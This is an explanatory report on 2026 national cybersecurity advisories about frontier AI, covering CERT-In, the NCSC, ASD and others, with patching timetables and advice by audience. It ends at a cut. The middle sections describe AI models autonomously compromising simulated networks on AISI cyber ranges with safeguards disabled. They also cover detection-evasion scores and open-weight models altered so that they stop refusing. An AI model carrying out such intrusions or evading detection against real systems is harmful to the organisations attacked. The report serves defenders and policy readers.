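# National cybersecurity advisories on frontier AI threats: what agencies recommend, what they can require and how incidents must be reported

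## What is a national CERT, and why did frontier AI become its concern?

A national CERT (computer emergency response team) is a government body that warns a country's organisations and residents about cyber threats, receives incident reports and helps victims respond. Some countries call theirs a CSIRT (computer security incident response team) or a national cyber security centre. India's is CERT-In (the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team), the United Kingdom's is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and in Australia the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) does this work. For most of their history, these bodies dealt with software flaws that people found and attacks that people carried out. In January 2024, the NCSC warned that AI would strengthen attackers. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Warnings became more urgent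 in April 2026 because these models could by then find and exploit flaws faster than most organisations can fix them.

### Origins and functions

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. The program, known as the Morris worm, reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those then online, and made many of them too slow to use. Administrators at different universities separately worked out much the same fixes, because they had no central contact and the network they normally used to share information was failing. Within weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff answered a telephone line, collected reports, passed details of flaws to manufacturers and published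 warnings, but they had no power to order anyone to act.

Other countries copied the arrangement over the following two decades, often starting in a university or research network and moving it into government later. India set up CERT-In in 2004, and Parliament later gave it a legal mandate in section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000. According to *CERT-In* (2026), published by the government's Press Information Bureau, the agency shares threat information with organisations in every sector, coordinates the response to large incidents, runs exercises (122 in 2025, with about 1,570 organisations taking part) and approves security audit firms. It also gives the public free tools for cleaning infected devices, and specialised teams for finance and electricity work under it. The Bureau reports that CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents in 2025 but doesn't break them down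 by severity, so the total is a poor guide to how much help any one victim received.

A regulator sets rules for an industry, inspects the firms in it and penalises those that break the rules, as the Reserve Bank of India does with banks. The NCSC, by contrast, cannot fine anyone. This is partly deliberate, because a response team depends on victims contacting it, and a company that expects a penalty has a reason to wait. CERT-In is a partial exception, since section 70B also lets it issue binding orders and demand information.

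Police investigate to identify and prosecute offenders, while a CERT works to restore the victim's systems and warn other potential victims. These aims can conflict when detectives want a machine left untouched as evidence and its owner wants it wiped and back in use quickly. CERT-In helps investigators with forensics but leaves prosecution to them.

The boundary between national CERTs and intelligence agencies is much less clear. CERT-In answers to a civilian ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and ASD is Australia's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Such an agency can see more than a civilian team, but outsiders cannot check the classified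 part of its reasoning. It may also want to keep a flaw secret for its own operations, whereas a CERT always wants the flaw fixed.

### One flaw, from discovery to attack

The Log4j case illustrates the main terms used in the warnings. Log4j is a free software component that programmers build into their products to record what those products do. In late November 2021, a security researcher at Alibaba Cloud privately told Log4j's volunteer maintainers that it contained a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. This one could let an outsider take control of a server. The maintainers wrote a *patch*, a software update that removes a vulnerability, and published it around 10 December, just as the flaw became public knowledge.

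Somebody already had an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. The network company Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from 1 December in its past traffic. During those days the Log4j vulnerability was a *zero-day*, meaning that attackers were exploiting it before a patch existed. On 10 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its public catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, which lists those that attackers are known to have used.

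The patch did not end the problem, because Log4j was built into thousands of other products. Each vendor had to issue its own update, and each customer had to find out which of its systems contained Log4j and install the updates. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, places the main danger of AI in the period between a patch's release and its installation, when attackers can study the disclosed flaw and target everyone who has not installed the patch. If AI models help researchers find many more flaws, the backlog of uninstalled patches grows too. The paper cites figures from a tracking site showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because they cover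 only flaws that attackers did exploit, and attackers have had only a few months to exploit those disclosed in 2026.

### What the agencies publish

In 2025 CERT-In issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories. An alert is a short, urgent notice of a particular active threat. A vulnerability note covers one flaw, the products that contain it and the remedy. An advisory recommends measures against a broader danger, as CERT-In's February 2025 advisory did for satellite communications, but carries no penalty of its own. Guidance is standing advice that need not respond to a particular event. In September 2025, for example, CERT-In published 15 basic security controls for micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs, the Indian legal term for smaller businesses).

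A direction, by contrast, is issued under a statute, and its recipients must follow it or face a penalty. CERT-In's six-hour deadline for reporting incidents comes from a direction of April 2022. A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding, because agencies in different countries use "guidelines", "advisory" and "directive" differently. Readers can look instead for the section of law it cites.

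### April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for security work at the time, but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. It promised them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, the freely shared code that most commercial products depend on.

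Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By comparison, IAPS reports that an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and that such finds numbered in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, then found more than 500. Most of this evidence comes from the developers, and IAPS wants governments to build the capacity to check it. IAPS also points out that Glasswing's partners were mostly makers of office and internet technology, and that the programme appeared to leave out the big suppliers of control equipment for power grids, water plants and factories, whose customers find patching hardest.

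OpenAI followed that month with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for security work, which it likewise offered to vetted defenders rather than the general public. National agencies had begun to react by then. ASD published its first notice two days after Anthropic's announcement, and CERT-In and others issued advisories later.

According to ASD's (2026) follow-up notice of 30 April, Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as earlier AI-assisted efforts had found. Mozilla fixed them in a single release. Since these flaws remained after specialists had examined Firefox for two decades, software that has had less scrutiny probably contains many more.

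The figure supports little beyond that, because it counts defects and doesn't show how many of the 271 an intruder could have turned into a working exploit. Mozilla stressed that the model had found no new classes of vulnerability, only more of the familiar ones, and faster. Mozilla's experience is also hard to transfer to other organisations, because Mozilla has engineers who can fix hundreds of flaws for one release and can deliver the fixes to users automatically. A small supplier of hospital software might spend a year on a list that long. ASD concluded that the main threat from AI was acceleration, and that AI brought no novel tactics or techniques.

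### The test ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests whether a model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, which counts of flaws don't measure. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through alone. In April it reported on a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a 32-step route to compromise that the designers had built in. Mythos completed the route in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to IAPS, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos was the first model to finish it, but it failed on a separate range that imitated industrial control systems.

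ASD found these results somewhat reassuring. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and the model often got stuck and needed prompting from a person when the environment was more complex or divided into separate zones. Existing defences still slowed the model down when they were properly set up.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls but again no human defenders. It imitates the office network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) writes that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted attack route, so a model has to find its own. The AI Security Institute's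 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin adds the times and costs.

| Model | Runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

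The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same network, and the several headlines that set those five hours against the five months of construction were comparing passing a test with building one. Officials' expectations are a better measure of how surprising the result was. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had not expected a model to solve the range until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

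AISI also reported that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before on its ranges. These findings cast some doubt on ASD's judgement in April that AI adds speed and nothing new, so that judgement now needs fresh evidence. They do not refute it, because a model can do original research and still find a familiar kind of flaw.

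The test's conditions limit what can be concluded from it. AISI switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse or restrict help with hacking, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the exercise. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden, kept their access or done damage against human defenders. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

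The most awkward limitation is that AISI misconfigured the network, so the models could reach more of its internal systems from the start than the design allowed. They had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore better evidence about moving through a hardened network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", arguing that the new behaviour points to abilities the range did not measure.

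How far this applies to real systems depends on whether the targets are hardened. OpenAI gives a model its top cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical", if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating, particularly on the second condition. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, is more reserved about the older of the two models. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

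The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better protected than a network that follows many good practices but has nobody monitoring it. Irregular's separate exercises in evading detection support this reading, since GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy every time, scored 51%. Astra's gains over Sol were in finding and exploiting flaws. The risk to an organisation that monitors its network well has therefore grown less than the range result alone would suggest.

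The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, in Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), which quotes the post at length, the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if the organisation responds in time.

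The NCSC's timetable also makes OpenAI's safeguards less reassuring. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trail the best closed models by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach similar capability during 2027. Anyone who runs one on their own computers can change it so that it no longer refuses requests.

Evidence from real attacks has lagged behind evidence from laboratories. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British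 ministry became public that autumn.

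## What do the advisories tell large firms, small firms and individuals to do?

On 26 April 2026, CERT-In issued advisory CIAD-2026-0020, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", in response to the new models and rated it high severity. The advisory gives separate advice to organisations, micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), and individuals. Most other agencies wrote either one list for every organisation or instructions for the people who run corporate networks. The measures differ much less than the audiences, and nearly all of them predate frontier AI. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies listed five actions for business leaders and acknowledged that these "are not new, but are now urgent". The usefulness of the advice therefore depends mostly on whether each group has the staff and money to do familiar things faster and more thoroughly.

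### Large organisations

An attacker usually looks for a way in, gets in, moves from the first machine to more valuable ones, and finally steals data, locks it for ransom or shuts something down. CERT-In warned that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can carry out these attacks with minimal human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). Most of the measures CERT-In recommends to organisations obstruct one of these steps.

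Attackers begin by scanning the internet for machines that respond. CERT-In therefore asks organisations to keep strict control of the systems they expose, remove services they don't need and stop using default passwords. They should also treat old VPNs as high-risk, according to Dhanam's *AI cyber threat alert*. A VPN (virtual private network) gives remote staff an encrypted connection into the company's network. Its server has to face the internet, so a flaw in it can let an intruder bypass the firewall. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 15 April, tells firms to find every development and test system that faces the internet, and to disconnect any they cannot put behind strict access controls. Programmers often set up such systems in a hurry, sometimes with copies of real customer data, and then nobody maintains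 them.

Attackers usually get in through an unpatched flaw or a stolen login. CERT-In wants organisations to patch critical flaws within 24 hours, which helps only once a patch exists. Against stolen logins, it recommends multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. MFA stops an attacker who has only a bought or guessed password. It is weaker against phishing, where attackers use fake messages and websites to trick people into revealing secrets. A fake login page can collect the code along with the password and pass it to the real site within seconds.

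A hardware security key closes that gap because it responds only to the website where its owner registered it, so a fake page gets nothing usable. CERT-In recommends verifying identity with hardware, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) asked organisations on 24 June to use "phishing-resistant" MFA. For systems that cannot support any MFA, Singapore advises accepting connections only from approved network addresses.

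An intruder who breaks into a company network typically controls one ordinary machine and wants to reach the payroll database or the backup server. Traditional networks make this easy because they trust whatever is already inside. Under *zero trust*, which CERT-In recommends, systems check the user, the device and the permission at every request, even when it comes from inside the network. *Microsegmentation* divides the network into small zones with their own rules, so that a receptionist's computer cannot connect to the payroll database. The shipping company Maersk lacked such barriers in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread through its offices around the world. The company had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

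The evidence is mixed on whether these barriers work against the newest models. Separate network zones often held up Mythos in April. GPT-6.2 Astra later solved the Zero Energy range, but AISI's configuration error makes it a poor test of segmentation in particular.

Monitoring doesn't block an attack by itself, but it lets defenders interrupt one before the final step. CERT-In asks organisations to check their logs (the records that systems keep of who did what and when) more often and to set up alerts for unusual activity. For example, if an accountant's login opens forty servers at three in the morning, someone on duty should find out at once. Monitoring depends more on staff than any other measure on the list. The range results make it more pressing because they show how far the models can get on a network that nobody is watching.

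The remaining measures limit the damage. *India Raises the Alarm* (Kumar, 2026) lists protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. CERT-In also recommends 3-2-1 backups, meaning three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy kept off-site. The off-site copy matters because ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can charge for the key, often destroys any backup it can reach. Maersk recovered the directory of its users and machines only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one copy before NotPetya reached it.

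CERT-In's most unusual request is that organisations prepare for several large incidents at once and hold drills built around AI. Most existing plans would fail such a drill if the law firm commentary in Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) is right that they assume one incident at a time and a response that takes days. An attacker who can run many AI agents in parallel can attack several of a company's systems at once. An exercise might combine ransomware in one office, a fraudulent payment request and an outage at the cloud supplier on the same morning, and may well show that the company's plans for all three rely on the same two engineers.

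In May CERT-In followed the advisory with a three-phase road map. Kumar describes the phases as immediate readiness, controls on companies' own use of AI, and the use of AI in defence. Firms are to keep a register of their AI systems and, before making a high-value payment, to confirm that an executive really ordered it.

New Zealand's NCSC divides its advice by role in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (23 April 2026). Senior leaders get questions to put to their security teams, such as how the firm would cope if it had to patch much more often, what its last rehearsal found, or how better resourcing would help. Network defenders get a technical list much like Singapore's. The division makes sense because the people who know that patching is behind schedule can seldom pay for more engineers.

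The UK NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), published in May, warns of a rush of software updates. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, blames "technical debt", the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. He expects AI to force a correction across open-source and commercial software. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, he recommended starting with technology on the edge of the network and moving inwards to cloud and internal systems. This order gives teams that cannot do everything at once more help than another call for speed would.

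The agencies agree less about whether organisations should use frontier AI in their own defence. ASD told Australian organisations that the new models meant they would need more than good fundamentals, and that they needed to consider how AI could help protect their systems. A month later, the Australian Department of Home Affairs advised government bodies that they did not immediately need to get involved with such models if their fundamentals were right, as GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* (2026) reports. Both put the basics first, so their positions are closer than they sound.

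New Zealand's NCSC advises network defenders in its June guidance, *Frontier AI* (2026), that an organisation scanning its own code with AI needs a way to discard false alarms and to rank and fix what remains. Otherwise, the scan just adds to the backlog. The agency also advises running the model in an isolated test environment with as few permissions as possible, and warns that an AI service may send the organisation's source code to the vendor.

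### Small firms

Few small businesses employ security staff, and CERT-In's advice to MSMEs takes this into account. Shubham (2026), in *Government issues advisory against AI-driven cyber attacks for MSMEs, organisations and individuals*, reports that it suggests automatic updates, managed security services and secure backups. Automatic updates fix known flaws without anyone having to read bulletins or decide which flaws are urgent. They don't help with software that its maker no longer supports, and many small firms also own routers, tills or workshop machines that never update automatically.

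A managed security service provider monitors its customers' systems remotely for a fee, spreading the cost of specialist staff across them. For a ten-person company, this is about the only realistic way to have somebody respond to an alarm at night. But the provider needs privileged access to every customer's systems, which gives attackers a new route in. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in remote management software from the American company Kaseya, which many providers used. Kaseya estimated that the ransomware reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses, many of them small offices and shops that had never dealt with Kaseya themselves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations to make sure their providers have strong security, but a shop owner can do little to check this.

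The MSME tier also includes harder tasks. Dhanam also lists staff training and a warning against unverified AI tools, which could leak customer data or turn out to be malware. Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge* reports that CERT-In also wants small firms to keep system logs, track their IT assets and review the risks of third-party software. Unlike turning on automatic updates, which anyone can do in an afternoon, reviewing third-party software is continuous work and takes knowledge that most owners don't have.

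Even the simpler measures appear to be far from universal. A British government survey published in 2025 found that 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 30% monitored what users did on their systems. Most British businesses are very small, so these figures largely describe small firms. In the government's latest figures, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack within twelve months. The true rates are probably higher, because firms that don't monitor their systems may miss attacks.

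The evidence for India is weaker. Kumar writes that most MSMEs have no full-time security team or regular vulnerability assessments, which is plausible, but cites no survey of them. Kumar also cites a 2026 report from ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, in which only 7% of respondents were confident of their organisation's defences against ransomware.

The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* (2026), published on 15 April, directs small firms to existing schemes. It tells them to use the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit, get certified under Cyber Essentials and join Early Warning, a free service that notifies organisations of potential attacks on them. Early Warning suits small firms particularly well because the NCSC monitors for attacks, although someone at the firm still has to act on the alerts. The letter also says that certification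 is neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses. The government runs the scheme and wants more firms to join, so its claim about the cost needs supporting evidence from the firms themselves.

ASD's notice of 30 April gives the same six points of advice to small businesses, large organisations and government. One of them, to build layered systems that assume a breach and restrict an intruder's movement, is practical for a network architect but not for a café owner. In January, New Zealand's NCSC (2026) published guidance specifically for small businesses, jointly with ASD and an Australian small business council. It covers the risks of using tools such as ChatGPT, including data leaks and unreliable output, but not attacks by people who use AI.

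### The 15 controls for MSMEs

CERT-In had already written a much more detailed list for small firms. *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)* (2025) is dated 1 September 2025, almost eight months before the frontier AI advisory. It makes 45 numbered recommendations across 15 areas, including asset management, patching, passwords, backups, suppliers and physical security. An owner can mark each recommendation as done or not done, and an auditor can ask for evidence.

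The advisory's general advice on strong passwords corresponds to specific recommendations that a second person can verify: at least 8 to 12 characters, a temporary lock after three to five failed attempts, and MFA for critical systems, administrators and remote access. The list also recommends that firms train staff at least twice a year, keep logs for 180 days in India and review access rights at least every quarter. It recommends that independent specialists test business-critical systems for vulnerabilities once a year.

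However, only seven of the 45 recommendations set a numerical threshold like these, and the one on patching doesn't. It says firms should apply patches "regularly", so an auditor has no clear ground for failing a firm that patches every six months. This gap is serious because much of the danger from AI falls between a patch's release and its installation. Cyber Essentials covers only five technical areas, but it sets a 14-day limit for important updates. A shorter list with fixed deadlines would probably protect a small company better than a longer one that sets no deadline for the most urgent item.

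A few items are also dated. CERT-In wants passwords to expire at set intervals, which the UK's NCSC has advised against for years because people just make small, predictable changes to their old password. CERT-In also recommends hiding the Wi-Fi network's name, although common scanning tools can reveal hidden names. Neither measure does much harm, but each takes attention that a small firm could give to backups.

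Commentators disagree about whether the audits are compulsory, but on CERT-In's wording they are optional. MSMEs "may" have one done by an auditing firm CERT-In has approved, and they may use its 45-item list to assess themselves. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *CERT-In issues guidelines to strengthen cybersecurity in MSMEs*, describes a yearly baseline audit as mandatory for all MSMEs. The list also repeats some duties that bind firms anyway, such as reporting incidents within six hours, so a reader cannot easily tell which items are advice.

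How much of the list a small firm can carry out depends on what each item consumes:

- **An afternoon's work.** The owner turns on MFA, Wi-Fi encryption and the built-in firewall, changes default passwords and removes unused programs.
- **A regular habit.** Somebody makes an offline backup each week, tries now and then to restore from it, and closes the accounts of people who leave.
- **Outside help.** Most firms would have to pay for log analysis, the yearly vulnerability assessment and the email settings that stop others from forging the company's address.
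- **More staff or bargaining power than the firm has.** CERT-In asks for separate people to handle administrative, financial and data functions, which a company of three cannot arrange. It also asks firms to hold every supplier to the same standards they apply internally, and no large cloud company will accept security terms from a village printer.

The MSME category is very broad. India defines it by investment and turnover, and since April 2025 a medium enterprise can turn over up to 5 billion rupees a year. A manufacturer of that size can afford a security team and would gain from all 45 recommendations. A self-employed tailor with a phone and a payment app is in the same category but could use perhaps ten of them. The UK's website separates sole traders from small and medium organisations, which better reflects their different capacities.

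### Individuals

CERT-In's advice to individuals focuses more on deception than on software. AI removes several signs that once helped people recognise fraud, such as clumsy grammar or a message in the wrong language. A criminal who speaks only English can now write a fluent message in Tamil or Marathi and adapt it to each recipient. CERT-In also warns of deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person.

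The best defence is to verify an unexpected request through a separate channel, for instance by calling the person on a number already saved in the phone. This works however convincing the fake is, because the victim doesn't have to judge whether the message is real. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about US$25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee had doubted the original email but was reassured by the call. Calling the finance chief's known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

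CERT-In also tells individuals to keep their devices up to date, use strong passwords and MFA, and avoid downloads from untrusted sources. The Mainstream's *CERT-In warns advanced AI systems are accelerating cyberattack risks* adds Wi-Fi with WPA3 encryption (the newest common standard), regular backups, a VPN on public networks and a review of privacy settings. Updates and MFA are more valuable than a VPN because they protect against common attacks. A VPN on public Wi-Fi adds less than it once did, since nearly all websites now encrypt their traffic. Tighter privacy settings give an impersonator less material, though much of it may already be public.

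The Singaporean, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand warnings are written for organisations. The UK's NCSC has standing pages for individuals and families, separate from its posts about frontier AI. Agencies could reasonably leave individuals out of such warnings, since individuals cannot segment their bank's network or patch its servers. But phishing often succeeds against employees at home or on their personal phones, which is a reason to include individuals.

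### How the agencies divide their audiences

Unlike most of the other agencies, Ireland's NCSC addressed AI developers. Its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* says that developers should not release potentially dangerous capabilities without safeguards, arrangements for disclosing flaws and real engagement with national CSIRTs. The agency approved of Anthropic's restricted release and wanted more trusted companies and governments to get access. Its advice to Irish organisations was conventional. O'Shea (2026) reports in *Advice on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview cybersecurity model* that the agency told them to check their inventories, patching and unsupported components, and to expect disclosures to come faster over the coming months, which would be hardest on those with old systems.

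Canada published guidance before its June statement. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* presents the models as both a risk that organisations must reduce and a tool they can use. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from OSFI, the regulator of Canada's banks and insurers, dates that guidance to April and refers financial firms to it. Japan acted more directly through government, passing its instructions of 9 October down through ministries. The United States took part in the Five Eyes statement through CISA and the National Security Agency.

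| Date (2026) | Issuer | Audience | Distinctive demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Enterprises | Disconnect test systems that lack strict access controls; treat serious flaws as urgent incidents |
| 15 April | UK government | Business leaders, with a separate tool for small firms | Get Cyber Essentials and ask suppliers to meet it; join Early Warning |
| By 16 April | Ireland's NCSC | Organisations and AI developers | Check unsupported components; developers to engage with national CSIRTs |
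| 23 April | New Zealand's NCSC | Senior leaders and network defenders | Leaders to question their security teams and ask for regular reports |
| 26 April | CERT-In | Organisations, MSMEs and individuals | Prepare for simultaneous incidents; patch critical flaws within 24 hours |
| 30 April | ASD | Small, large and government bodies together | Assume breach; use AI for defence where appropriate |
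| May | UK's NCSC | All organisations | Prepare for a wave of patches, starting at the network's edge |
| 18 June | New Zealand's NCSC | Network defenders | Assume compromise; control any use of AI to find flaws |
| June | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Boards and executives | Give security leaders authority and money; replace unsupported systems |
| 24 June | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | All organisations | Check service providers; set rules for staff use of AI |

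### Who should carry the burden?

Dividing advice by size is practical because a small firm is more likely to follow a few instructions it understands than a long list it doesn't. Small firms also can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. Verma (2026), in *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk*, argues that automated tools can test and exploit so many systems so quickly that formerly low-risk ones become worthwhile targets. This is supported by ASD's finding that researchers had already used inexpensive open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. Attackers can also reach a large firm through a small one. The criminals who stole details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target in 2013 got in with a login stolen from its refrigeration contractor.

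The Target case also shows why size is a poor measure of how much security a firm needs. The contractor was small, but the harm it could do depended on its access to Target's network. A six-person company that maintains the records software of two hundred clinics needs stronger security than a furniture factory with five hundred workers, but a scheme based on turnover puts it in the easier tier. Britain's letter deals with this indirectly by asking large firms to extend Cyber Essentials requirements to their suppliers, so that the customer who bears the risk sets the standard. The supplier still pays to meet it, perhaps several times over if its customers want different evidence.

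A more fundamental objection is that the advisories ask millions of users to make up for defects that a few manufacturers could remove. A single Mozilla release that fixed the flaws Mythos had found did more for Firefox users than any advice could have. Changing default settings is similarly effective. Google turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million accounts in 2021 and, by its own figures, compromises of those accounts fell by half. These users had mostly ignored years of advice to turn it on themselves. Buyers also find it hard to judge a product's security before purchase, so a manufacturer that spends more on security may gain few customers.

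The agencies accept part of this argument. The Five Eyes agencies want "secure by design" and "secure by default" to become standard practice, meaning that makers should build products with fewer flaws and ship them with the protections switched on. But all five of their practical actions are for the organisations that use the products, and the agencies address vendors only in a closing appeal to industry. The UK's NCSC has placed the blame differently over time. Whitehouse wrote in May that both producers and users of technology carry technical debt, whereas the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Large companies and public bodies can reasonably be told to spend more, but a small shop usually buys what its supplier offers.

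But manufacturers cannot take on all the work of security. No software maker can stop an employee from paying a fraudulent invoice, and some patches don't take effect until someone restarts the machine. Much of the code in commercial products also comes from volunteers, like those who maintained Log4j, who have no money for this work and no contract with the firms that depend on them. Relying on a few providers for security is also risky because one failure can reach all their customers at once, as the Kaseya attack showed.

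Each measure can be assigned to whoever is best placed to carry it out. Software makers can turn on updates and MFA by default for everyone at once, and service providers can supply the monitoring that small firms will never staff themselves. The owner of a small firm still has to keep a working backup and call the supplier to confirm an unusual invoice before paying it. In its MSME tier, CERT-In already shifts some work to software makers and service providers by recommending automatic updates and managed services. But it also asks small firms to review third-party software and vet every supplier, which are the measures in the tier they are least able to carry out.

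## How fast are organisations told to patch, and can they do it?

In its April advisory, CERT-In gave organisations a single time limit for patching, 24 hours for critical flaws. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), published on 25 May 2026, sets graded limits that depend on how serious the flaw is, whether attackers already use it and where the affected system sits. CERT-In calls these limits "indicative", so they carry no penalty on their own.

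| Flaw and affected system | What CERT-In expects | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited flaw on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" (most valuable) systems | Contain at once, then patch, mitigate or remove exposure | 12 hours "where feasible" |
| Critical flaw that outsiders can reach | Patch, mitigate or remove exposure | 1 day |
| Known exploited flaw on internal systems | Patch or mitigate, unless other protections are in place and documented | 1 day |
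| Critical flaw on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate | 3 days |
| High-severity flaw | Patch or mitigate, according to risk | 5 days |
| Flaw with no patch yet | Isolate the system, restrict access, monitor it more closely or switch off the affected feature | Until a patch exists |

CERT-In still gives organisations one day to patch critical flaws that outsiders can reach. It has cut the limit to 12 hours for flaws that attackers are already using against exposed or especially valuable systems, and it allows three days for critical flaws deeper in the network. The longer limit for internal flaws makes sense because an intruder usually needs a foothold in the network before using them.

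CERT-In doesn't state when each time limit starts. A flaw's publication, the release of a patch and a firm's own detection of the flaw can be days apart, so the starting point matters a great deal when the limit is 12 hours. The timetable also has no row for a critical flaw on an ordinary internal machine, such as a receptionist's computer. Five days is the natural reading, since it would be odd to allow more time for a critical flaw than for a high-severity one.

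### The 60-day roadmap

A firm can meet a 12-hour limit only if it knows what systems it has, which of them face the internet, and who may shut a system down at night. CERT-In sets out a 60-day programme to build this readiness. In the first week, a firm makes named people accountable for security, lists its critical and internet-facing systems, and turns on MFA for critical access. It also scans for flaws, patches those that are critical or known to be exploited, and starts keeping security logs.

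From day 8 to day 30, the firm combines monitoring of its computers, cloud services and user accounts, and begins scanning continuously. It lists its AI systems, checks its suppliers, and rehearses responding to a ransomware attack and restoring from backup. In the second month, it brings in a *red team*, people who attack the firm with its permission, and automates more of its detection and response.

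CERT-In's sequence is sensible because it puts exposed systems first. The pace seems unrealistic for a firm that starts with no inventory, since finding forgotten servers alone can take more than a week. In 2026, US federal agencies got 180 days to meet a more lenient timetable, even though they had worked under patching deadlines for years.

### Ranking the flaws

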